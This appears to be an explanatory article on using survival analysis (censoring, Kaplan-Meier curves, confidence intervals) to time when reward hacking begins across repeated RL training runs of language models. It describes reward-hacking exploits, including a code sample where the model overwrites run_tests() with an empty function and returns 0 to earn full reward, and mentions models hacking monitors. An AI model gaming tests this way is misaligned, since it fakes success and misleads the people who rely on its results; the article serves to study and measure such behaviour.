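# Survival analysis of the training step at which reward hacking begins

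## Reward hacking, repeated training runs and the onset step

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a model high reward in training without accomplishing the task its designers intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and the model is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In language models, hacking often becomes common only partway through training. For dozens or hundreds of updates, most answers are real attempts at the task, and then a large share of them begin to use an exploit. When researchers repeat the same training, hacking becomes common earlier in some runs than in others, and some runs end before it does. The training step at which it becomes common can therefore be treated as a waiting time and studied with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use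 for the time until a patient dies or relapses.

### A training run

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, sampling each at random from probabilities it computes. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several complete answers, called rollouts, to each prompt in a collection, for example a set of programming problems. When a task takes many turns, like repairing a large code base, the whole episode counts as one rollout. An automatic check, such as a set of test cases for code, gives each rollout a score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each such update, from one batch of rollouts, is a training step.

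In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on 992 programming problems for 400 steps. Each step used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 256 rollouts, so a full pass through the problems took 62 steps and a whole run used just over 100,000 rollouts. An answer earned 3 points for passing all the tests and half a point for being valid Python.

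Raw scores make a poor training signal, because a score that is excellent on a hard problem may be mediocre on an easy one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in this and many similar experiments, deals with this by comparing each rollout only with the others from the same prompt. In the outline that *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives, the rollout with reward R_i gets the advantage

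A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A positive advantage makes a rollout's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. For example, if one of 16 rollouts on a hard problem passes the tests and gets a reward of 3.5, while the other 15 only compile and get 0.5, the mean reward is about 0.69 and the standard deviation about 0.73. The success then has an advantage of about +3.9, and each failure has one of about −0.26. If eight of the 16 had passed, each success would have had an advantage of only +1, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. If all 16 rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and *RePO* (2025) notes that this weakens the signal from that prompt.

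A recipe consists of the starting model, the prompts and their order, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt, all of which researchers choose before the first step. This use of the term follows *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026). A run is one complete execution of a recipe with one random seed, the number that initializes the software's random-number generators. A run's horizon is the step at which researchers plan to stop it.

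### An answer that writes its own tests

A reward captures only part of what its designers want. Passing tests is good evidence that code works, for example, but code can pass its tests without working. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that training reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward, even if it violates what the designers intended. Known exploits in coding tasks include deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and making the program exit early with a status code that signals success.

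A simple exploit appears in the experiments of both Wong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues. The prompt gives a programming problem and adds that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. It does not show the function. The model is free to define a function of that name in its own answer, and if it does, the new definition takes the place of the real one. For a problem that asks for the largest number obtainable by joining three binary numbers, an exploit can be as short as this:

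```python
class Solution:
    def maxGoodNumber(self, nums):
        return 0

def run_tests():
    pass
```

The method returns zero whatever the input, and the test function checks nothing. Since nothing raises an error, the answer earns the full 3.5 points. Wong and colleagues also observed versions that look more like real work, with tests that print values without comparing them, check only the simple examples in the problem statement, or match the model's own wrong solution.

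GRPO gives a successful exploit the same credit as an honest solution. If a group of 16 contains one correct solution, one exploit and 14 failures, the correct solution and the exploit both get an advantage of about +2.6. But the exploit has an edge over time, because the same few lines work on every problem in the set, while a correct algorithm for one problem may be useless for the next.

To count exploits, researchers need a check that the training reward does not use. Deng et al. and Wong et al. both run the real tests for this purpose and label every rollout. They differ on answers that solve the problem but also replace the test function. Deng et al. call such an answer a hack if the replacement is harmful, meaning that it accepts a placeholder solution, rejects the reference solution or is strictly weaker than the real tests. Wong et al. put correct answers that overwrite the tests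 in a separate category. The share of rollouts that count as hacking therefore depends on the labelling scheme, even before anyone chooses a threshold.

### Why runs of one recipe differ

The most obvious reason repeated runs differ is that they sample different rollouts. If one answer in 10,000 contains the exploit at the start of training, a batch of 256 rollouts has about a 2.5% chance of including one. By chance alone, one run may produce the exploit in the first few steps and another only after a hundred. The difference persists because each update changes the model that generates the next batch.

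Data order also matters, because the first examples of reward hacking may come early if the prompts that make the exploit easiest happen to fall early. Deng and colleagues count order as part of the training recipe, whereas Wong and colleagues run each experiment ten times with seeds that shuffle the training data. The spread among those ten onset steps therefore reflects both data order and random sampling, and it may be wider than it would be across ten runs with one fixed order.

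A less obvious source is numerical noise. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) explains that this noise enters training because the software can use different low-level routines depending on the hardware, batch size or number format, and mathematically equivalent routines may add in different orders. This tiny discrepancy can change the choice of a single token, which may then change the rest of the answer, its reward and the next update.

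Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied a behaviour other than reward hacking. They measured how often a model admits that its attempt at an arithmetic puzzle has failed, which the reward neither encouraged nor punished. Across 20 runs of 300 steps, the admission rate ended between 26% and 90%, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%. To separate the sources of this variation, they then held the seed and data order fixed and changed only how the software split each batch for processing, which leaves the exact mathematics unchanged. Across six such settings, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%. When they repeated one setting unchanged, all five repetitions were bit-for-bit identical.

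Feng and colleagues also saved the full training state at step 150 and continued from it several times, varying only the randomness in the later rollouts. In the most extreme of eight such tests, ten continuations ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%. The typical spread was much smaller, with a median standard deviation of ten percentage points. Chance can therefore still affect a run's outcome midway through training.

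These figures do not apply directly to reward hacking. Admission of failure could drift because no reward constrained it, and Feng and colleagues found that behaviours vary most when training constrains them weakly. An exploit earns reward, so once it appears in the rollouts, training pushes towards it in every run. Runs should therefore differ more in when they reach their final behaviour than in what that behaviour is, though this is an inference that the admission experiment did not test.

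A training recipe has a probability distribution of onset steps rather than a single one, and each run is one draw from that distribution. Deng and colleagues therefore set out to predict the whole distribution for a given recipe. Comparing two recipes with one run each provides only weak evidence about which tends to have the later onset, because the difference may be due to the random seeds.

### Three rules for dating the onset

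Reward hacking usually increases gradually over training, so researchers need a rule for choosing a single step as its onset. Let H_t be the share of rollouts at step t that show the exploit, and choose a threshold τ. The onset step is the first t at which H_t ≥ τ. At least three versions of this rule are in use.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, consider hacking to have begun only when the hack rate is at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, so that a single unusual batch doesn't count. They classify an answer as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests that set the reward and below 0.1 on the complete ones. Deng and colleagues use the first step at which at least half of all rollouts are hacks. In their comparison, Wong and colleagues consider a model to be hacking once answers that exploit the loophole outnumber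 correct ones.

An invented run, with an evaluation every ten steps, shows how the rules come apart.

| Step | Exploits | Correct answers | Rule that dates onset here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 18% | 34% | none |
| 120 | 29% | 33% | at least 25%, twice in a row |
| 130 | 38% | 30% | exploits outnumber correct answers |
| 140 | 56% | 22% | at least 50% |

Even the first rule is somewhat ambiguous, because the second reading comes only at step 130 and an analyst could reasonably record that step as the onset instead.

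Part of this order follows from the definitions. If no rollout counts as both an exploit and a correct answer, exploits that make up more than half of all rollouts must outnumber correct answers. Apart from exact ties, the comparison rule therefore never gives a later onset than the 50% rule on the same labels. Either the comparison rule or the 25% rule can give the earlier onset. On very hard problems, where perhaps 10% of answers are correct, exploits outnumber correct answers once they reach 11%. On easy problems, they may pass 25% long before they outnumber correct answers. Because the share of exploits needed to meet the comparison rule depends on task difficulty, the rule is a natural measure of what the model mostly does but is awkward for comparing easy and hard problem sets.

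The choice of threshold can also determine whether an onset is recorded at all. In the main experiment of Beigi and colleagues, the hack rate met their rule for onset at about step 164, was near 40% at step 180 and levelled off around 65%. A 50% threshold would have put the onset after step 180, and no onset would have been recorded with a 70% threshold.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the onset date depends on the rule used to set it. A second language model grades open-ended answers, and the researchers add a bonus for a known quirk, such as particular words or a particular layout. Their rule dates onset to when the reward with the bonus diverges from the grade without it and the quirk is also common among top-scoring answers. They applied 12 pairs of thresholds to each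 of six runs that hacked. In the run with the sharpest transition, all 12 onset dates fell between steps 91 and 95. In the run with the most gradual transition, they ranged from step 301 to step 443. The choice of thresholds therefore makes little difference when an exploit spreads abruptly, but it can shift the onset date by more than a hundred steps when the exploit spreads slowly.

The best choice among the three rules depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to stop a run before it is spoiled has reason to prefer a low threshold, while someone studying when hacking comes to dominate has reason to prefer a high one. For the statistics, it matters that a single rule is fixed in advance and applied to every run under comparison. From here on, the onset step is the first training step at which a stated measure of hacking crosses a stated threshold.

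### Six runs out of ten

Even with a rule for identifying onset, ten runs often yield fewer than ten onset steps. Wong and colleagues found that only 60% of runs on their easiest problem set hacked within the 400-step horizon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six of ten runs began hacking at steps 90, 130, 170, 210, 260 and 340, and that the other four reached step 400 without hacking. The average of the six is 200, but it leaves out the runs that lasted longest. Counting the other four as 400 raises the average to 280, which is still too low because their onset, if it ever occurs, comes after step 400. Statisticians call runs like these four right-censored.

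Three runs began hacking in the first 200 steps and three more in the next 200. All ten runs were at risk in the first period but only seven in the second, so the proportion of at-risk runs that began hacking rose from 30% to 43%. It is hard to tell from these counts alone what the typical onset step is for this recipe, or how the risk of hacking changed during training.

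## Recording runs as time-to-event data

Survival analysis needs a number of steps and a flag for each run. If reward hacking began during the run, the number is the step at which it began and the flag is 1. Otherwise, the number is the last step researchers observed and the flag is 0. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* (Piovani, Nikolopoulos and Bonovas, 2021) describes the same layout for medical data, with extra codes for events that prevent the one under study.

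The count also needs a starting point. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) advises researchers to state what the event is and when observation starts and finishes. For a training run, the natural start is step 0, before any update to the model. If researchers save one run at step 150 and continue it ten times, the continuations don't count as separate runs from step 0, because they share their first 150 steps. They show only how onset varies from that saved state.

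Here are ten invented runs of one recipe, with a horizon of 400 steps and onset at a 50% hack rate:

| Runs | Recorded step | Flag | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 80, 110, 150, 150, 220, 310 | 1 | Reached onset |
| One | 200 | 0 | Hardware fault |
| Three | 400, 400, 400 | 0 | Reached the horizon unhacked |

### Steps, rollouts or tokens

A step is a convenient unit of time, but the number of rollouts in it depends on the training recipe. Deng and colleagues vary the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64, so a step with 16 prompts can use between 256 and 1,024 rollouts. If raising the number per prompt from 16 to 64 moved the typical onset from step 120 to step 60, hacking would begin after half as many steps but twice as many rollouts (61,440 instead of 30,720).

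*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares batch sizes after equal numbers of rollouts. The researchers consider it inappropriate to compare them after equal numbers of updates, because the run with the larger batch has by then learned from more samples.

*Two Clocks* (Li, Quan et al., 2026) shows how much the timing of a failure can differ when measured in optimizer steps and in rollouts, though the failure it studied was training breakdown, not reward hacking. It trained a small mathematics model with several batch sizes and recorded when training broke down. The learning rate rose with the square root of the batch size, a common rule. Some runs had no ratio clip, a safeguard that limits how far the updates from one batch can push the probability of a token. Without the clip, a run with 512 rollouts per batch failed after 648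 optimizer steps, and runs with 4,096 failed after only 56 to 80. All of these runs failed after roughly 30,000 to 50,000 rollouts.

In this experiment, "step" can mean either a batch or an optimizer update. The software split each batch into eight parts and updated the model on each part in turn, so 81 batches correspond to 648 optimizer steps. The same failure could therefore be recorded at step 81 or step 648.

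Li, Quan and colleagues explain the agreement in rollouts by supposing that a run fails once the model has drifted a fixed distance. If b is the number of rollouts per optimizer step, η the learning rate and C a constant, their model puts failure after

N = C√b / η

rollouts. Under the square-root rule, η = κ√b for some constant κ, so N = C/κ and the batch size drops out.

Measuring time in rollouts does not always align runs with different batch sizes either. Restoring the clip delayed failure about twofold for the small batch and fourfold for the large one, so the two no longer failed after similar numbers of rollouts. When Li, Wang and colleagues doubled the batch without raising the learning rate, the model needed 67% more rollouts to reach a target accuracy but only 75% to 83% as many updates, so neither measure gave equal times. Neither team measured reward hacking, which may well follow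 a different pattern. A comparison across batch sizes should therefore give onset in both steps and rollouts.

Tokens track compute more closely than steps or rollouts do when answers vary in length, but they can also distort time within a run. An exploit that returns zero and empties the test function is much shorter than most honest solutions, so a step may use fewer tokens as hacking spreads. With a fixed batch size, switching from steps to rollouts multiplies every onset by the same number, but switching to tokens can change the order of the onsets across runs.

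### Two misleading averages

The average onset of the six hacked runs is step 170. This average covers only runs that hacked within 400 steps. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) use the same kind of average for the point at which a small network reaches 99% accuracy. They leave out runs that never got there and state that their averages describe completion within the training budget. Such an average is misleading when used to rank recipes. A recipe with only one hacked run in ten, at step 90, would have an average of 90 and would look worse than this one.

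Capping the four unhacked runs at 400 gives an average of (1,020 + 4 × 400) / 10 = 262, which isn't the mean onset either. If some runs of a recipe would never hack, the mean onset has no finite value. Capping also counts 200 unhacked steps that the run with the hardware fault never trained for. So 262 is only an upper limit on the restricted mean for these ten runs, which is the average number of unhacked steps within the first 400. If the faulty run would have hacked at step 201, the restricted mean would be 242.

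Capping can leave the median unchanged. If the faulted run had instead reached step 400 unhacked, the median of the ten runs would be 265, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth onsets (220 and 310), no matter when after step 400 the four unhacked runs would have hacked. But the fault occurred at step 200, so that run might have hacked as early as step 201. That onset would then be the fifth, and the median would fall to 210.5. The four earliest onsets stay the same whatever would have happened after step 200, so capping still doesn't affect a low quantile such as the 20th percentile.

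Capping generally does not distort a median or low quantile that lies below the horizon, provided that researchers followed every run to onset or to the horizon. Deng and colleagues record the horizon as the onset step for runs that showed no hacking, and they evaluate their predictions on medians and 20th percentiles, which can meet these conditions.

### Onset after, before or between observations

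*A Bayesian Survival Analysis on Long COVID and Non-Long COVID Patients* defines three ways an event time can be incomplete. A time is right-censored at c if researchers know only that it is c or later, left-censored if they know only that it is c or earlier, and interval-censored if they know only that it lies between two values.

Right censoring is the usual case for training runs. A flag of 0 means that onset had not happened yet, and does not show that the recipe is immune. Wang and colleagues tried eight combinations of data set and rewarded quirk, and two produced no hacking. They suggest that the quirk was rare in those settings and that the model may have needed many more steps to discover it.

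Interval censoring arises when researchers measure hacking only at checkpoints. Suppose they evaluate the ten runs every 50 steps. The run with onset at 80 shows no hacking at step 50 but does at step 100, so they record its onset as the pair (50, 100). *Bayesian Spatial Survival Analysis of Duration to Cure* uses the same format for tuberculosis patients who gave samples every month or two, recording a lower and an upper limit for each patient's time of cure. The two limits are equal if the time is known exactly, and the upper limit is extremely large if the time is right-censored.

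Recording the first checkpoint that shows hacking as the onset, as many researchers would, makes hacking appear to start later than it did. The six onsets would become 100, 150, 150, 150, 250 and 350, and their average would rise from 170 to 192 without any change in the runs. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling the training rollouts at every step. Checkpoints also miss brief episodes. If the hack rate crosses the threshold at step 110 and falls back before step 150, the record will contain a later crossing or none.

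Left censoring occurs when the hack rate is already above the threshold at the first measurement. If that measurement comes at step 50, onset was somewhere in the first 50 steps. If it comes at step 0, the starting model had the exploit before this training began, perhaps from an earlier stage of training. All runs of a recipe share a starting model, so they would all have this problem. Recording their onsets as step 1 would make the recipe seem to produce hacking very quickly, even though there was no waiting time to measure.

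A starting rate just below the threshold is almost as bad. If 45% of rollouts show the exploit and the threshold is 50%, a batch of 256 independent rollouts has about a 6% chance of crossing it by luck, so most runs would record an onset within 20 steps even if training changed nothing. The baseline exploit rate is therefore worth measuring carefully before the first update. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem for this purpose in their experiments with the overwritten test function.

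### Why a run stopped

Standard methods assume that a run that stopped early was as likely to begin reward hacking later as the runs that were still going. Clark and colleagues call this non-informative censoring. Stopping at a training step chosen in advance satisfies the assumption, and so does a hardware fault unrelated to the model's behaviour. The assumption is more doubtful when the run caused its own crash, for example because the answers grew too long for the available memory.

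The assumption fails when researchers stop runs that look suspicious. Suppose they stop two of the ten runs once 30% of rollouts are exploits, at steps 100 and 210, and that each would have reached the 50% threshold ten steps later. The data then contain four onsets instead of six. The analysis also assumes that the run stopped at step 100 had the same risk of onset as the eight other runs still unhacked at that point, none of which reached onset before step 150. This underestimates the stopped run's risk and makes the recipe look safer than it is. If researchers stopped every run at 30%, they would never record an onset.

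Selective stopping can bias the result in the other direction. To save computing time, researchers may end runs in which nothing seems to be happening. Those runs are probably the least likely to hack soon, so losing them makes hacking appear to start earlier than it does.

Clark and colleagues point out that a few such losses cause little bias in a large study. With ten runs, however, two losses are a fifth of the sample. The cleanest solution is to let every run reach its horizon. If that costs too much, researchers can set the threshold for onset at or below the level of hacking that makes them stop a run, so that onset has already been recorded when the run stops. If the data already contain suspicious stops, two analyses can bracket the answer. One counts each stop as an onset at that step, and the other assumes the run would have reached the horizon without hacking.

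### Collapse before hacking

Sometimes the software keeps running after the model has stopped working. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of failures in reinforcement learning for language models, describes entropy collapse, in which the model loses nearly all randomness in its choice of tokens and gives identical answers to a prompt. One sign is a sudden jump in the model's distance from its starting point over steps 20 to 50. A later form occurs between steps 80 and 200, after a stable period, if the learning rate stays at its peak.

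A model that has collapsed into repeating one answer is unlikely to sample a new exploit. Collapse is therefore a competing event, which *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) defines as one that rules out the event of interest or changes its probability. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), five of eight runs with identical code collapsed, and one seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. Those runs trained world models, which predict how an environment will change, so the collapse rate may not carry over to language models.

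Collapse should not count as ordinary censoring, as the ten runs show. Suppose the run that ended at step 200 had collapsed instead of losing its hardware. Five other runs were still unhacked at that step, and two of them reached onset by step 400. Ordinary censoring therefore assigns the missing run a 40% chance of hacking by step 400, which brings the estimate to 6.4 hacked runs out of ten, or 64%. That estimate is reasonable for a hardware fault, but a collapsed model has almost no chance of hacking, so the right figure is six out of ten.

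Satagopan and colleagues describe a calculation that gives the right figure even when other runs are censored. Let G be the estimated probability that a run has had neither event so far. At each onset step, multiply the value of G just before that step by the number of onsets, divide by the number of runs still at risk, and add up the results:

cumulative incidence = Σ G × (onsets / runs at risk).

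Here the onsets up to step 150 contribute 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. The collapse at step 200 then lowers G from 0.6 to 0.5. The onset at step 220 adds 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1 and the onset at step 310 adds 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1, so the total is 0.6.

If the collapse is permanent and all runs have the same horizon, the collapsed run can simply stay in the data as unhacked until step 400. Piovani and colleagues recommend the same approach for patients who are discharged after an acute infection and can no longer die of it in hospital.

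Some readers may care more about when these runs would have hacked if none had collapsed. Censoring runs at collapse answers that question only if collapse and hacking are independent. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* explains that data of this kind can't test independence, because once one event has happened, nobody can observe when the other would have. To find out, researchers would have to prevent the collapse and train again, which means using a different recipe.

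Wong and colleagues instead combine the two events. They also count a run as hacking if the share of correct answers falls below half of the starting model's, about 6%. They saw such degeneration only in certain experiments with monitors, and they regard it as a way of hacking the monitor. With a combined event, nobody has to decide which kind of failure came first. Clark and colleagues prefer death from any cause to death from one disease for a similar reason, since doctors can misclassify the cause. However, the step recorded for a combined event no longer marks when an exploit spread.

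Researchers who keep the events separate need to fix a rule for collapse in advance, as they do for onset. Li, Quan and colleagues count a run as failed when its accuracy drops below half of its best value so far or, if that never happens, when its gradients stay unusually large. The accuracy rule suits their mathematics problems but would work poorly for code with a known exploit. Correct answers also become rare when exploits replace them, so the rule could label a successful hack as a collapse. Measuring how much the answers vary would not fully solve this problem, because a model that uses one exploit everywhere may also repeat itself. The rule should at least require that few of the answers are exploits.

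### One experiment, two data sets

The ten recorded times depend on the 50% threshold. Suppose that with a 25% threshold the six hacked runs reach onset at steps 70, 95, 140, 105, 190 and 240, and that one of the three runs at the horizon, whose hack rate levelled off at 35%, reaches onset at step 330. There would then be seven onsets and three censored runs, and the two runs that tied at step 150 would be 35 steps apart.

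Lowering the threshold moves each of the original six onsets earlier, by 30 steps on average. But the average onset over hacked runs barely changes, from step 170 to step 167, because the lower threshold also adds a run with a late onset. The change in that average therefore understates the threshold's effect.

Researchers should report both the low-threshold and the high-threshold data sets. Wang and colleagues also give each run a main onset date, the most common one across their 12 pairs of thresholds, together with the earliest and latest dates. This range resembles interval censoring but is different, because more frequent measurements would narrow an interval between checkpoints but would not settle which threshold is right.

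### What to publish

A reader can redo the analysis from a table with one row for every run the researchers launched. Song and Ye show that such accounting is feasible on a large scale. They list 370 of the 17,360 outcomes in their main map of model and data sizes as unresolved. Piovani and colleagues ask authors to state how they handled censoring and to print the number still at risk below each survival curve.

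Some facts apply to all runs and belong in the caption: the labelling rule, the baseline exploit rate, the horizon, the steps between measurements, the number of prompts and rollouts per step, and the average number of tokens per rollout. If evaluations are far apart, each onset should be a pair of steps. For the ten invented runs, with measurements at every step, the table would be:

| Seed | Onset at 25% | Onset at 50% | Last step observed | Reason for ending |
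|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 80 | 400 | Horizon |
| 2 | 95 | 110 | 400 | Horizon |
| 3 | 140 | 150 | 400 | Horizon |
| 4 | 105 | 150 | 400 | Horizon |
| 5 | 190 | 220 | 400 | Horizon |
| 6 | 240 | 310 | 400 | Horizon |
| 7 | None | None | 200 | Hardware fault |
| 8 | 330 | None | 400 | Horizon |
| 9 | None | None | 400 | Horizon |
| 10 | None | None | 400 | Horizon |

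## The Kaplan-Meier curve of unhacked runs

The survival function S(t) is the probability that a run has not reached onset, defined here as a 50% hack rate, by step t. For the first 200 steps, it can be estimated as the fraction of the ten runs that are still unhacked. Nine were unhacked after step 80, eight after step 110 and six after step 150, so the estimates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. A hardware fault then ended one of the six. Because it is unknown how long that run would have stayed unhacked, the simple fraction can't be used for later steps.

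Kaplan and Meier (1958) gave the standard solution in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*. According to *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*, the two had worked on the problem separately as graduate students of John Tukey and merged their manuscripts on a journal editor's advice.

### A product of conditional probabilities

To be unhacked after step 110, a run has to get past step 80 and then past step 110. If T is the onset step, then

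S(110) = P(T > 80) × P(T > 110, given T > 80).

The same split works at every later onset. Each factor concerns only the runs at risk, meaning those still unhacked and still training just before that step. If n_i runs are at risk at step t_i and d_i of them reach onset there, the estimated probability of getting past it is (n_i − d_i) / n_i. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is the product of these factors over all onset steps up to t:

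S(t) = Π (1 − d_i / n_i).

A step without an onset contributes a factor of one, so the curve is flat between onsets and drops only at them.

| Onset step | Runs at risk | Onsets | Factor | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 110 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 0.60 |
| 220 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.48 |
| 310 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.36 |

The fault at step 200 has no row, but it reduces the number of runs at risk from six to five. The onset at step 220 therefore removes a fifth of the remaining probability. With six runs at risk, it would have removed a sixth and left S at 0.50. If a fault and an onset have the same recorded step, Kaplan and Meier treat the onset as slightly earlier, so the run with the fault still counts as at risk.

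The method assumes nothing about the shape of S(t). Kaplan and Meier show that, among all possible distributions, the estimated one makes the observed data most likely. They also show that stretching the time axis leaves the heights of the curve unchanged. If we count rollouts instead of steps, with 256 rollouts per step, the drop at step 220 moves to rollout 56,320.

### Why the curve ends at 0.36

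Four of the ten runs never showed hacking, but the estimate of the unhacked fraction at step 400 is below 4/10 because ordinary censoring gives the faulty run the same 40% chance of hacking later as the five runs that continued.

Giving each run a starting weight of 0.1 shows the effect on the curve. When the faulty run drops out, its weight passes equally to the five remaining unhacked runs, so each then has 0.12. The three that reach the horizon have a total weight of 0.36.

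Leaving the faulty run out from the beginning would give 3/9, or 0.33. Kaplan and Meier call this the reduced-sample estimate, and it is valid here because all six hacked runs kept training to step 400. If researchers had stopped each run at its onset, they could not know which of the six would have had a fault later. They could then leave out only the runs that had a fault before hacking, which would make the unhacked share too low.

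The error can be large. In an example from Kaplan and Meier, 100 items go on test for two years and another 1,000 for one year. During the first year, 70 of the 100 and 750 of the 1,000 fail. In the second year, 15 of the remaining 30 in the smaller sample fail. Someone who ignores the 250 items whose test ended after a year is left with 15 survivors out of 850, or 1.8%. The smaller sample alone gives 15%. The product estimate uses both samples for the first year and the smaller one for the second:

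(30 + 250)/1,100 × 15/30 = 0.127.

Short runs can therefore help estimate survival over a longer period. A laboratory that can't afford to train every run for 800 steps could train all of them for 400 and extend a few, as long as it doesn't choose those few based on how they are behaving.

### Median and restricted mean

The median onset is the first step at which the curve is at or below 0.5. For the ten runs, this is step 220, where S falls from 0.60 to 0.48. If only three of the ten had hacked, the curve would have ended well above 0.5 and there would be no estimate of the median.

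The restricted mean always exists if at least one run reaches the chosen horizon. It is the area under the curve, which is a row of rectangles:

80 × 1 + 30 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.8 + 70 × 0.6 + 90 × 0.48 + 90 × 0.36 = 256.6 steps.

For ten runs, that is a total of 2,566 unhacked steps. The six hacked runs account for 1,020 and the three that reached the horizon for 1,200, which leaves 346 for the faulty run. It completed 200 of these, and the other 146 are an estimate based on the five runs that continued. The earlier average of 262 came from counting 400 steps for the faulty run instead of 346.

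A restricted mean depends on its horizon. For the same runs it is 169 steps up to step 200, so a fair comparison of two recipes needs the same horizon for both. Kaplan and Meier advise reporting the value of S at the horizon too, which here means giving the restricted mean of 257 steps along with the 36% of runs still unhacked. Their variance formula, with a correction they suggest for small numbers of events, gives a standard error of about 44 steps. A difference of 50 steps between two recipes with ten runs each could easily be due to chance.

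### Greenwood's formula

The uncertainty of the curve itself usually comes from a formula named after Greenwood, who derived a very similar one for life tables:

variance of S(t) = S(t)² × Σ d_i / [n_i (n_i − d_i)].

The formula rests on a common approximation for products, in which the squared relative error of the product is about equal to the sum of the squared relative errors of its factors. At step 310, the sum is

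1/(10 × 9) + 1/(9 × 8) + 2/(8 × 6) + 1/(5 × 4) + 1/(4 × 3) = 0.2.

The variance is therefore 0.36² × 0.2 = 0.026, and the standard error is 0.16. The last onset contributes 0.083 to the sum, more than the first four onsets together (0.067), because only four runs were at risk when it occurred. So uncertainty grows quickly towards the right of the curve.

Kaplan and Meier also convert the variance into an effective sample size, the number of complete runs that would give the same precision. At step 310 it is 0.36 × 0.64 / 0.026, or about 8.9, so the fault reduced the effective sample size by roughly one run.

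### Confidence intervals from ten runs

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.04 to 0.68 at step 310. It assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution centered on the true value, which is a poor approximation with ten runs. At step 80 the upper limit is 1.09, which is impossible for a probability. Before step 80 the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, even though ten unhacked runs cannot prove that no run of this recipe would hack that early. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* advises against normal intervals when failures are rare or absent, and warns that Greenwood's formula underestimates the variance.

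One common repair is to calculate the interval for log(−log S), which can take any value, and then convert the limits back to probabilities. The limits become

S^exp(±1.96 × s), where s = √(Greenwood's sum) / |log S|.

At step 310, s = 0.447 / 1.022 = 0.438, and exp(1.96 × 0.438) is about 2.36. The limits are 0.36^2.36 = 0.09 and 0.36^(1/2.36) = 0.65. Limits computed this way always lie between 0 and 1, but the method relies on a large-sample approximation and gives no interval before the first onset.

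Fay, Brittain and Proschan published the beta product confidence procedure, a method for small samples, in 2013. It uses the fact that, if onset times are continuous, the true S at a randomly chosen run's onset is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. S at the first of ten onsets is the largest of ten such numbers, so it follows a Beta(10, 1) distribution. Each later onset multiplies S by another independent random factor, which follows a Beta(n, 1) distribution, where n is the number of runs then at risk.

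In *Beta Product Confidence Procedure Confidence Intervals and Discrete Data*, Fay and Brittain define the upper limit as the 97.5th percentile of the product over the onsets so far. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of that product with one more factor, as if the next onset were about to happen. At step 310, the numbers at risk for the upper limit are 10, 9, 8, 7, 5 and 4, with the two onsets tied at step 150 counted one after the other. The lower limit adds a factor for the three runs left. The interval is 0.08 to 0.72.

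| Steps | S(t) | Normal | Log-log | Beta product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 80 | 1.00 | 1.00–1.00 | None | 0.69–1.00 |
| 80–109 | 0.90 | 0.71–1.09 | 0.47–0.99 | 0.55–1.00 |
| 110–149 | 0.80 | 0.55–1.05 | 0.41–0.95 | 0.44–0.97 |
| 220–309 | 0.48 | 0.16–0.80 | 0.16–0.74 | 0.15–0.81 |
| 310–399 | 0.36 | 0.04–0.68 | 0.09–0.65 | 0.08–0.72 |

Fay (2013) announced software for the method in *bpcp package for pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution* and explained that the lower limits of older methods can be wrong much too often at the right end of a curve with few events. In simulations with independent censoring, the new intervals contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level requires. They are somewhat wider than the older intervals. The current manual, *Beta Product Confidence Procedure for Right Censored Data* (Fay, 2026), recommends the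 procedure for a single sample and describes a variant whose coverage is closer to 95% on average but not guaranteed. For ten training runs, the version with guaranteed coverage seems the better default.

Without censoring, the beta product interval is the same as the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval, which some studies of training already report. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) found that all ten of its seeds crossed a threshold, and gives an interval of 69.2% to 100% for the true share. The same calculation gives the 0.69 in the first row of the table.

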